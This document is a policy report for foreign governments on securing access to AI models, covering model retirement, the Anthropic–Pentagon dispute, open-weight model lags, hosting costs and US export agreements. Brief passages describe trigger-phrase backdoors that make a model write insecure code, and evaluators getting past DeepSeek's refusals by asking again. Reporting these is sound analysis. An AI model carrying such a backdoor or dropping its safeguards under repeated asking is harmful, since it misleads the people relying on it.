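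Sixty days is short for a tax authority that spent a year checking the old version for errors and bias. Customers in restricted programmes have less information to plan with. OpenAI will shut down a preview of its GPT-5.5 cyber model in February 2027 and recommends replacing it with "the most capable cyber model available to you", which depends on what the customer has permission to use.

The choice of host can affect how long a partner keeps access to a model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stays on Amazon Bedrock until April 2027, more than four months after Anthropic removed it from its own service, although customers may have to pay more from January. OpenAI and Amazon both allow for private arrangements to extend access beyond the normal end date. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of retired models and hopes to make them available again at some point, but a ministry can't rely on that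 when planning a service. Many agencies would find a contract that guarantees a particular version for five years more useful than the right to tune it.

### How two usage limits led to a fight with the Pentagon

The US military's disagreement with Anthropic shows how much a provider's limits can matter. Anthropic was one of four American companies that received Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI contractors to accept "all lawful uses", according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary that sides with the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted to exclude two uses, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. These were fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered current models too unreliable, and mass domestic surveillance of Americans.

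Anthropic refused to drop them. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth also said that nobody who did business with the US military could do business with Anthropic.

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results. In August, a federal judge in California struck down one designation and Hegseth's order to contractors, finding that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That decision lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but doesn't bar other federal agencies from buying Claude.

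The appeals court thought the Pentagon's fears were reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) cites two pieces of evidence. Claude had declined to answer questions from one agency's researchers, and Anthropic had said that its terms of use ruled out a possible military operation. The court accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but held that the definition of a supply-chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge thought the statute required malicious intent.

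The decision may not be final. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed several similar rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

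### What a foreign defence ministry should take from it

The Danish defence ministry could hardly expect to win concessions that Anthropic denied the Pentagon. It also has fewer alternatives. By May, the Pentagon had arranged for eight other technology companies, including Google and xAI, to supply its classified systems. Denmark could change providers too, but for a closed model of similar quality it would almost certainly have to choose another American company.

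The appeals court's reasoning applies at least as well to a foreign buyer. If the Pentagon can reasonably fear that an American company's model will refuse a lawful task in the middle of an operation, Denmark has more reason to fear it, because the company might disagree with Denmark about what Danish law allows. Some ministries may still prefer a provider with firm limits, and a parliament worried about autonomous weapons might welcome a supplier that won't support them. But Anthropic framed its surveillance exception around Americans, so it may not protect Danes.

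A sealed deployment runs on a disconnected machine, so the provider couldn't add new refusals without delivering an update. The ministry could therefore test the model on realistic tasks beforehand and know that it would behave much the same in a crisis, but it generally couldn't remove the refusals it found.

Danish companies have a more immediate concern. Under Hegseth's original order, a shipyard that supplied parts to the US Navy might have had to stop using Claude, even to write its Danish invoices. The California ruling removed that threat, at least for now, but the Pentagon can still use the surviving designation to bar the shipyard from using Claude in its Navy work.

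## How far can open-weight models replace access to closed ones?

Open-weight models can replace closed ones for most of a ministry's office work, such as translating, summarising and searching documents. They are less adequate for finding software flaws, where the best closed models have a clear lead. By most estimates, the strongest open models are four to eight months behind the strongest closed ones. The leading open models are mostly Chinese, and in October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls that could eventually stop their developers from publishing new models.

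### What a partner can download

Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably the strongest model that a partner country can download. Moonshot AI put its weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The table lists it with the main alternatives. Some of the licence descriptions come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

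| Model | Developer | Weights published | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | November 2026 | Moonshot's own, with conditions for large hosts and large products |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | June 2026 | MIT |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek, China | April 2026 | Unrestricted, according to Epoch AI |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, United States | August 2025 | Unrestricted, according to Epoch AI |
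| Llama 4 Scout | Meta, United States | April 2025 | Restricted use |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral AI, France | December 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | Mistral AI, France | March 2026 | Apache 2.0 |

MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard software licences that let a government use, alter and redistribute a model for almost any purpose if it keeps the legal notices. Restricted licences can exclude some users. Meta's terms for Llama 4, for example, withhold the licence from companies based in the European Union.

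Moonshot's licence also allows use, modification and redistribution, but Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes two conditions. A company that offers the model to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign an agreement with Moonshot. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. Neither condition applies to a ministry that runs Kimi for its own staff. But a large national cloud company hired to run Kimi for the whole government would probably need Moonshot's agreement, which would give a Chinese developer some say over the service. If India built a citizens' helpline on Kimi, it might have to show the model's name to every user.

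A government that won't use Chinese models has weaker open-weight models to choose from. The American ones are mostly older or smaller. Mistral AI claims that its Large 3 model matched the best open models of its kind on general requests when it came out, and that it is particularly good at conversations in languages other than English and Chinese, which would matter in Greece or Estonia. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national model projects built wholly or partly on Mistral's models, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland.

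### Four months, or perhaps eight

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between January and late May 2026, the best open model scored an average of eight points below the best closed one, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Open models lagged by an average of four months, up from three in an earlier analysis that ran to October 2025.

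Epoch AI calculates the lag in months by taking the best open model available on each day and finding the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This test is generous to open models, because Epoch resamples its benchmark scores and recalculates the index many times, and counts the open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If the open model had to have the higher score outright, the average lag would be six months.

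The true lag may be longer still. Developers can tune their models to do well on public tests, and open models tend to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares the two and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private tests can overstate it. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose mistakes can make a model look worse than it is.

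The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated somewhat longer lags than Epoch's main figure. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that CAISI put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May and GLM-5.2 about six months behind in July. CAISI (2026) nonetheless called GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release.

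All of these estimates leave out unreleased models, so the gap between open-weight models and what OpenAI or Anthropic has internally is larger. This makes little practical difference to most partners, since they couldn't use those unreleased models anyway.

A single score also hides how uneven the models are. Moonshot's own results, reproduced in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, include these:

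| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 65.7 | 66.4 | 58.2 |
| OfficeQA Pro v2 (questions about financial documents) | 64.4 | 62.2 | 54.4 |
| Program Bench (programming) | 31.5 | 65.0 | 50.0 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific computing) | 38.1 | 63.3 | 68.1 |

A national laboratory would immediately notice what it had lost by choosing Kimi, though a finance ministry that looked only at the second row might think it had lost nothing. Developers choose which tests to publish, so independent results are more useful. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open models but 13th overall on Agent Arena, which is based on more than 17,500 sessions in which real users gave AI agents long tasks.

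The gap between open and closed models is much wider for a government that excludes Chinese developers. On Epoch AI's index in the spring, GPT-5.5 Pro, a closed frontier model, scored 159.4. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model, scored 151.6, which was 7.8 points lower. The American open model gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8, which was 18.6 points below GPT-5.5 Pro and slightly below o1, a closed model that OpenAI released in December 2024.

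None of these measures shows how well a model handles Estonian court rulings or Danish tax letters. A ministry can find out cheaply by giving a few hundred of its own documents to an open-weight model and a closed one, then asking its staff to compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

### Finding and exploiting software flaws

Britain's AI Security Institute estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are four to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity, compared with a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025.

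The shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks, such as analysing a program or breaking weak encryption. GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The longer figure comes from simulated networks that a model has to attack without help. One of these requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them than tasks.

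Both results compare open models with closed ones from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. So a lag of four to seven months doesn't mean that a model like Mythos Preview will be available to download by November.

Later tests suggest that the jump is hard to match. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly evaluated Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. But K3 never ran code of its choice in any of 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the best comparison models did so in 20 on average. K3 did complete one simulated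 network attack, though the network had no defenders and set off no alarms.

Moonshot then removed cybersecurity data from the training of its next model, K3.1 Pro, to limit misuse, according to Metro Libre. On the company's internal test, the released model solves 81 per cent of the problems, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version without the restriction. Anyone who downloads the weights, including a ministry that only wants to repair its own software, gets the weaker version.

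An open model may still be more useful to a particular partner than the closed models it can access. A Portuguese hospital that isn't approved for Mythos can use Fable 5.2, whose filters block most security testing. An open model is less capable but will attempt the work. It can also be much cheaper. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a defender could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the same money. Repeated runs may find a flaw that the model usually misses, though not one that is beyond its ability.

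### Servers for a ministry of 10,000 people

Suppose a ministry wants to run Mistral Large 4, which has about 1.05 trillion parameters, and can get the weights on acceptable terms. At one byte per parameter, they fill 1,050 gigabytes. A common type of AI server holds eight Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes of fast memory each:

8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes

1,128 − 1,050 = 78 gigabytes left over

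The model fits, but the ministry also needs memory for its users' requests. For each token in a conversation, the server stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new token. The amount depends on the model's design. The estimate below assumes 0.1 megabytes per token, and makes these assumptions about the staff:

- each of the 10,000 employees sends 10 requests per working day, or 100,000 in total
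- a fifth of the requests arrive in the busiest hour
- each request has 7,400 tokens of instructions and documents (about a dozen pages) and gets an answer of 600 tokens
- the model writes 20 tokens per second, so each answer takes 30 seconds

The number of requests in progress at any moment in the busiest hour is:

20,000 × 30 ÷ 3,600 = 167

Each request takes up 8,000 tokens, or 0.8 gigabytes of memory, so together the requests need about 133 gigabytes. One server has only 78 gigabytes to spare, and the software that runs the model needs some of that. If the ministry links two servers and divides one copy of the model between them, they have about 1,200 gigabytes to spare. The second server increases the room for requests about fifteenfold because the weights take up no more space than before.

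Memory is a tighter limit here than computing speed. Models of this size generally use only a small part of their weights for each token. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion. If Mistral Large 4 uses a similar share, the requests would need roughly a ninth of the two servers' theoretical maximum speed. Real speeds are well below that maximum but probably still sufficient.

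The ministry would also want a second pair of servers, so that a failed chip or a software update doesn't leave 10,000 people without the system. That makes four servers with 32 chips. If each server costs $400,000 and lasts four years, the hardware costs $400,000 a year. Electricity and cooling might add $90,000, and eight engineers at $120,000 each would cost $960,000. The total is about $1.45 million a year, two thirds of it for the engineers.

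The same requests would cost about $2.1 million a year at Fable 5.2's price, assuming 250 working days. At Moonshot's own price for Kimi K3.1 Pro ($2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens), they would cost about $520,000, but the ministry would be sending its documents to a Chinese company.

These totals depend heavily on how much the model writes. If it produces 3,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the bill for Fable 5.2 rises to about $5.1 million. The ministry's own costs would hardly change, but it would have about 1,000 longer requests in progress at once. These would nearly fill one pair of servers, so the ministry would have to use both pairs in the busiest hours and accept slower service when one broke down.

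A smaller ministry could save money by compressing the weights to half a byte each. They would then take up 525 gigabytes, leaving room on a single server for many requests. Compression usually reduces quality somewhat, so the ministry should test the compressed model in its own language. Even when compressed this way, Kimi K3.1 Pro is too large for one such server because it needs about 1.4 terabytes, according to IT之家. At its full size of 5.6 terabytes, it would need six servers.

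All of this assumes that the ministry can buy the chips, which is far from certain in Malaysia or Brazil.

### Does it matter that a model is Chinese?

Many governments already face this choice. In mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, according to the National Law Review. After the June order against Anthropic, Saif Khan predicted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) that much of the world would come to prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier ones, at least on the margin.

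Running a downloaded model on a disconnected machine, with software the ministry has checked, is much less risky than using a Chinese company's app, which sends every document to the company's servers.

A hidden flaw in the model is harder to rule out. Researchers have trained models to behave normally until a certain phrase appears in the prompt and then, for example, write insecure code. Ordinary testing can miss this because testers don't know which phrase to try. There appears to be no public proof that a major Chinese developer has done this, but a defence ministry can't conclude from that that none has. The ministry could reasonably use a Chinese model to summarise newspapers but not to write software for a weapons system.

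Political bias is easier to find. According to Just Security (2026), CAISI has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025, which found significant security vulnerabilities and deep ideological alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI exports, so a partner may want to check these findings, and it can do so by running the same tests on the open weights. Bias about Taiwan's history would be a serious problem in a model that drafts a foreign ministry's briefings but would hardly matter in one that sorts invoices. Fine-tuning can reduce the bias but may not remove all of it.

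Some critics worry more about dependence. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* argues that Europe would replace one dependency with another if it adopted Chinese open models uncritically. Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) compares China's approach to Huawei's in telecoms, where the profit and influence come from selling everything around the free product.

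The comparison with American hosted models is somewhat unfair to the Chinese ones, because Beijing can't switch off a copy of Kimi in Lisbon the way Washington switched off Fable 5. The dependence comes later, when Lisbon wants a newer version or has bought Chinese cloud services and chips to go with the model. A government can limit this dependence by running the model on standard hardware and keeping its fine-tuning data and tests in a form that works with other models.

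### Safeguards that the user has to supply

Chinese open models refuse few dangerous requests. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive cyber operations in the joint British and American tests, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but AISI got around the refusals by asking again. Anyone with the weights can usually train a model to stop refusing, even if it refused reliably at first.

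A provider of hosted models can also watch for misuse, filter requests and ban users. A ministry can do the same for its own copy of a published model because it controls the servers, though nobody can do it for every copy. The ministry can log requests, add a filter and decide which employees may use the model for security testing. The eight engineers in the example would spend part of their time on this. A small agency that downloaded a model and gave it to everyone without such controls would be less protected than with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription.

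The ministry's filters don't protect it from outsiders who download the same model. AISI treats open models' lag behind closed ones as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Partners without early access to those systems miss much of that time, and a country that relies entirely on open models gets each new ability at the same time as attackers.

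### Will developers keep publishing weights?

Several large developers have already become more selective about which weights they publish. Alibaba published many of its earlier Qwen models, including a large one in July 2025, but Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API. Meta, once the leading American publisher of weights, kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026 but released an open model, Muse Glimmer, in August. OpenAI published gpt-oss in 2025 but keeps its flagship models closed.

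After the release of Kimi K3, American companies also feared that Washington might ban open weights. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and more than 20 others signed a joint letter against a ban, and OpenAI joined them a few days later, according to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*. In the letter, which Microsoft (2026) published, the companies argue that open models give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. Many of the signatories sell chips or cloud services that people use to run open models, so they also have a financial interest in opposing a ban.

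The larger uncertainty is whether Beijing will restrict foreign access to Chinese models. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) cites a Reuters report of 7 July that China was considering export controls on its own models. The Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, and the options went as far as forbidding publication, according to The Wire China (2026).

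In August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) described a system taking shape in which developers could publish basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive ones would stay in China. Cheung and Wang also wrote that Beijing might hesitate to go further because open release partly makes up for China's shortage of computing power and gives its chipmakers models to design for.

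Beijing announced draft export controls in October. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the US think tank Center for a New American Security, describes them as a potential shift in China's longtime support for open weights. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing isn't stopping the flow of models now but is making clear that it can.

Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro only weeks after the draft appeared, which supports her reading. People have also predicted a crackdown since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, but the releases have continued, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* Still, if Beijing does introduce tiers, partners could lose the strongest Chinese models while still getting ones good enough for office work.

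If all strong open releases stopped for a year while closed models kept improving, a government would keep the weights it already had, but a lag of four months would grow to sixteen. That would be tolerable for translating letters, but dangerous for defending a power grid against attackers with newer tools. A partner can protect itself a little by storing copies of several models now, along with their licences and the software needed to run them. Storing these costs almost nothing compared with the servers.

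### Where export controls can still act

Khawam argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". US law exempts published weights from these controls, so the controls would have to target something else that a model's developers or users need. Existing US rules suggest several possible targets.

Restricting chips is the most obvious way for the US to limit the use of open-weight models abroad. Washington can't stop a Brazilian ministry from downloading Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the ministry needs a licence for the servers to run it unless it rents them from an American company. This control is slow because it doesn't affect chips the ministry already owns, and imprecise because BIS would be restricting the ministry's hospital records system along with the Chinese model.

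Limits on rented computing power restrict the developers of Chinese open-weight models more effectively than they restrict the users. Under the remote access rule, a data centre in Johor may lose its supply of chips if it rents too much capacity to Moonshot. The rule doesn't count capacity that a Malaysian ministry rents to run Moonshot's published model for its own staff, because the ministry is not a Chinese customer.

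Washington could also tighten limits on bulk API use of closed American models. This would slow Chinese companies down if they improve their models by distilling American ones, though by how much is uncertain. In their joint letter, the American companies deny that Kimi is based on stolen material and describe distillation as a technique that every major laboratory uses.

Controls on Chinese developers also affect partner countries, even if US officials don't intend it. If Moonshot has fewer chips and learns less from American models, its next open model will be weaker or arrive later. A Portuguese hospital that was never approved for Mythos would have to rely on that model.

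## What do US AI partnership agreements actually provide?

US AI partnership agreements mostly provide chips and general promises to cooperate. Qatar obtained the clearest commitment on 23 November 2026, when the Commerce Department agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips. The published terms of the main agreements do not commit the US government to supply the weights of a closed model or to keep a hosted one available. The government's programme for promoting AI exports does cover models, but it lets the seller decide whether the buyer gets a copy of the model or hosted access.

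### The American AI Exports Program

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack". A technology stack is the set of layers a working service needs, from chips to applications. According to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, the order is meant to strengthen American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on technology from US adversaries. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an AI export programme, and the department launched it on 21 October.

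Companies take part in consortia, and the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) describes two kinds. A pre-set consortium keeps a complete package on offer, which American officials present to foreign buyers as part of a "menu". An on-demand consortium forms for one deal and supplies only the layers that deal requires.

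Commerce received 78 proposals for pre-set packages during the application window from 1 April to 30 June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Officials said this exceeded their expectations, but GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), an analysis by a Berlin think tank, cites a Politico report that former Commerce officials had expected far more.

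The department had planned to decide on each proposal within 60 days of finding it complete, which meant late September at the latest. It named the first 33 consortia on 16 November. By then the administration had begun to write "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI", so the official name is now the American SI Exports Program.

### What a package must contain

Commerce set out the requirements in International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). Each package has to cover five layers:

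- hardware and infrastructure, such as chips, servers, networking and cloud services
- data pipelines and labelling systems, which prepare data for a model
- AI models and systems
- security for those models and systems
- applications for particular uses, such as healthcare, education or government administration

A consortium must be able to supply all five, but a buyer can choose only some of them.

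The Commerce Department presumes that the hardware is American enough if at least 51 per cent of its value comes from US manufacturing. Factories in Taiwan make many of the most advanced chips, so some packages may fall below that threshold. They can still qualify, because the Secretary of Commerce decides case by case whether a package serves the national interest, without a fixed scoring system.

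Foreign companies can join, but an American company has to lead each consortium, and a foreign group's US subsidiary doesn't count as American. GPPi reports that Nokia, Ericsson, SAP and Siemens were among the European companies that showed interest in 2025.

Chinese companies can't be members, subcontractors or local partners. The call seems to allow some Chinese hardware from other suppliers if the consortium discloses it. It excludes all Chinese models, including open-weight ones, so no consortium can offer Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though its customers could download the model for free.

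For companies from friendly countries, the rules are strictest on models. The owner of a closed model normally has to be at least 51 per cent American-owned and controlled. In exceptional cases, Commerce can accept a foreign company as a "National Champion Enterprise", which may then supply the models or most of the hardware, but only in a package for its home country. GPPi gives the example of Mistral AI, which could supply the models in a package for France if American companies supplied the infrastructure. Sarvam, which is building AI applications for the Indian armed forces, might do the same in India.

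The label is confusing because the administration is also planning a list of American "AI National Champions". IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the list will have more than 25 companies, possibly including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Commerce applies a looser test to open-weight models from friendly countries, accepting them if an American company handles deployment, fine-tuning, security and support. A consortium couldn't include one of Mistral's closed models in a package for Greece, but it could probably include Mistral Small 4, which Greece can download anyway. The Greek government would pay an American contractor to run the French model and could replace the contractor without losing the model.

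### Does the buyer get weights or an account?

The call for proposals doesn't define "AI models and systems". It neither requires nor forbids a consortium to hand over the weights of a closed model. Commerce promises to interpret the layers "expansively" so that companies can offer products they are able to deploy. Applicants must explain who will build, own, operate and support the package, including any cloud or managed services, but Commerce doesn't prescribe the arrangement.

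One company could therefore sell the Danish tax authority access to a model hosted in Virginia, while another could install an open-weight model on the authority's own servers. Both offers would satisfy the third layer, but the authority could keep using only the open-weight model if access were cut off.

Salesforce, an American business software company, appears to be selling hosted access. Its package runs on Hyperforce, the company's cloud architecture, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). Its AI agents use Salesforce's own xGen models and models from other companies. A foreign ministry that bought this package would depend on Salesforce and on any outside developer whose model the agents used.

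Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, described the programme as "sharing a trusted, sovereign AI stack with the world", according to the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026). Some packages may well be sovereign, but Commerce doesn't require the buyer to own the hardware, control the encryption keys, or be able to keep the system running after the seller leaves. A buyer that wants any of these has to negotiate for it.

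### Designation mainly helps the seller

The US Commerce Department offers designated consortia four kinds of help. US officials may introduce a consortium to foreign governments, present its package at official events, give its licence applications priority review, or refer it more quickly to sources of federal finance. A package receives "one or more" of these benefits when officials consider that to be in the US interest. Commerce guarantees neither a licence nor a loan, and The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* notes that selection is not an export contract.

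Priority review helps only where a sale needs a licence, so it matters mostly when a package supplies chips to a locally owned company in a country such as Malaysia or Saudi Arabia. That buyer may get a decision sooner, but the call doesn't commit BIS to applying an easier standard.

Designation adds even less to a partner's access to models. Closed weights generally need no licence at present, so there is usually no licensing process to speed up. The call also contains no protection against an order like the one in June. If Commerce restricted the model in the Danish tax authority's package, the authority could seek a remedy under its contract with the seller, but the US government would not have broken any promise to Denmark.

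Federal finance may be worth more, at least to poorer buyers. Applicants can ask for support including loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance. According to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* (2025), approved proposals can also get support through the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, which coordinates several federal agencies. GPPi expects much of the effort to go to large markets where Chinese companies are already strong, such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya. A Kenyan ministry choosing between an American package and cheap Chinese servers might care more about the interest rate than about the two models' benchmark scores.

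### Has anyone bought a package?

No foreign government appears to have announced the purchase of a designated package by early December 2026, which is unsurprising because Commerce named the first packages only about three weeks earlier. The Free Press Journal counts 19 lead companies behind the 33 consortia, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. Several of these companies lead more than one consortium. Applications for on-demand consortia opened on 30 November, and these consortia may produce the first sales because each forms around a particular deal.

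Similar projects from before Commerce designated its first package don't count as sales under the programme. For example, Cisco (2026) announced in August that systems with AMD's AI chips were running at Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. That was more than two months before the first designation.

The programme's effect will be hard to measure even after sales begin. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme could approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway.

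### Qatar's 300,000 chips

The agreement with Qatar is more specific. Through 2028, the U.S. Department of Commerce will authorise up to 100,000 chips for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 for data centres in Qatar that US companies operate (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

These are very large numbers. If all the chips were Nvidia B200s, each with a TPP of about 36,000, their combined computing power would be:

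300,000 × 36,000 = 10,800,000,000 TPP

The AI Diffusion Rule would have given a country in Qatar's position a basic allowance of 790 million TPP through 2027, although approved data centre companies could have received more. The new ceiling is almost 14 times that basic allowance.

Commerce has agreed to permit exports up to this limit, but Qatar still has to find a manufacturer willing to sell it the chips and then pay for them.

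Commerce's announcement does not mention models or weights. QAI could use its chips to train its own models or run any open-weight model. The full-size Kimi K3.1 Pro needs six servers with eight H200 chips each, so even if QAI bought only H200s, 100,000 of them could hold about 2,000 copies. QAI has no closed model to run on them, and would have to negotiate for one with a developer such as OpenAI or Google. If a developer refused, Qatar could still use that developer's models through an American company's data centre in Doha, but only as a hosted customer.

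### Britain, Japan and South Korea

Britain (18 September), Japan (28 October) and South Korea (29 October) each signed a "Technology Prosperity Deal" with the United States in 2025. All three deals are non-binding memoranda that cover AI and other technologies, such as quantum computing. They state what the governments intend to do, and neither side can enforce them in court.

The AI provisions of the British memorandum are mostly about research. The two governments plan a joint programme on AI for science, in fields such as medicine and fusion energy, and want to give researchers better access to computing power. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, are to exchange staff and work together to understand the most advanced models.

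The Japanese and South Korean texts contain similar plans for cooperation between testing institutes. They also provide for joint promotion of AI exports, including hardware, models and software. The texts therefore present both countries partly as fellow sellers, which reflects their importance in making chips and chipmaking equipment.

None of the three deals commits the United States to supplying closed weights or guarantees access to a hosted model. So when Commerce restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, Britain could only ask for an exemption as a favour.

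The deals also set no chip quota, but these countries hardly need one because they can buy chips without a licence. Two days after the South Korean deal, Nvidia announced that it would supply the country's government and companies with more than 260,000 chips, not far short of Qatar's total. South Korea didn't need an intergovernmental agreement to get them.

The US government put the British deal on hold in December 2025 over wider trade disputes, including one about Britain's digital services tax. The testing institutes kept working together, and jointly evaluated Kimi K3 in July 2026. No American company had to agree to share anything secret for that evaluation, because Moonshot AI was publishing the model's weights. The memorandum provides for cooperation between the institutes but doesn't promise either one a model to test, so it didn't prevent the White House's reported request in September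 to keep new models from AISI until American testers had finished.

### The Gulf states and India

The United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a framework for AI cooperation in May 2025. It provides for a very large data centre campus in Abu Dhabi and for American companies to run data centres and sell cloud services from the Emirates to the wider region. The published summaries describe hardware and hosted services but do not mention model weights. OpenAI's project on the same campus is a separate arrangement between companies.

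Saudi Arabia signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership in November 2025. The White House said it gives the kingdom access to leading American systems. As in the call for proposals, "systems" is ambiguous and could mean racks of chips or a chatbot. The official descriptions mention advanced chips and AI applications but no commitment on model weights.

India's arrangements are even less specific. In a joint statement on trade in February 2026, India and the United States said they would greatly increase trade in technology products, including GPUs, but gave no number. Later that month they announced an AI Opportunity Partnership, a statement of shared aims. Neither is known to promise weights or any particular hosted model. India can already buy advanced chips without a licence, so it, like South Korea, needed a quota less than Qatar did.

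### Pax Silica

The State Department leads Pax Silica, a group of countries that want to make AI supply chains less dependent on China. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration, in December 2025. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026, and GPPi reports that Germany and the EU signed in June.

The declaration covers everything from minerals and energy to chips and frontier models. It is a political statement and isn't legally binding. Members hope to cooperate on models, but the declaration doesn't entitle any of them to a copy of a model or to continued use of one.

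Pax Silica membership can bring some practical help. In August 2026, the State Department launched a programme under the agreement to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). But membership doesn't exempt countries from export controls. Singapore was a founding signatory, and 11 months later BIS put it among the five countries whose companies need a licence for advanced chips. Israel signed at the same time as Singapore, but Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that Israeli chip designers can't qualify as "authorized" under the November rule, so those without BIS's separate "approved" status face immediate disruption.

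| Agreement | Chips | Closed weights | Hosted models | Joint research | Joint testing | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, September 2025 | No quantity | No commitment | No guarantee | AI for science; access to computing power | AISI and CAISI to cooperate | No |
| Japan, October 2025 | No quantity | No commitment | Joint export promotion; no guarantee of supply | General cooperation | National institutes to cooperate | No |
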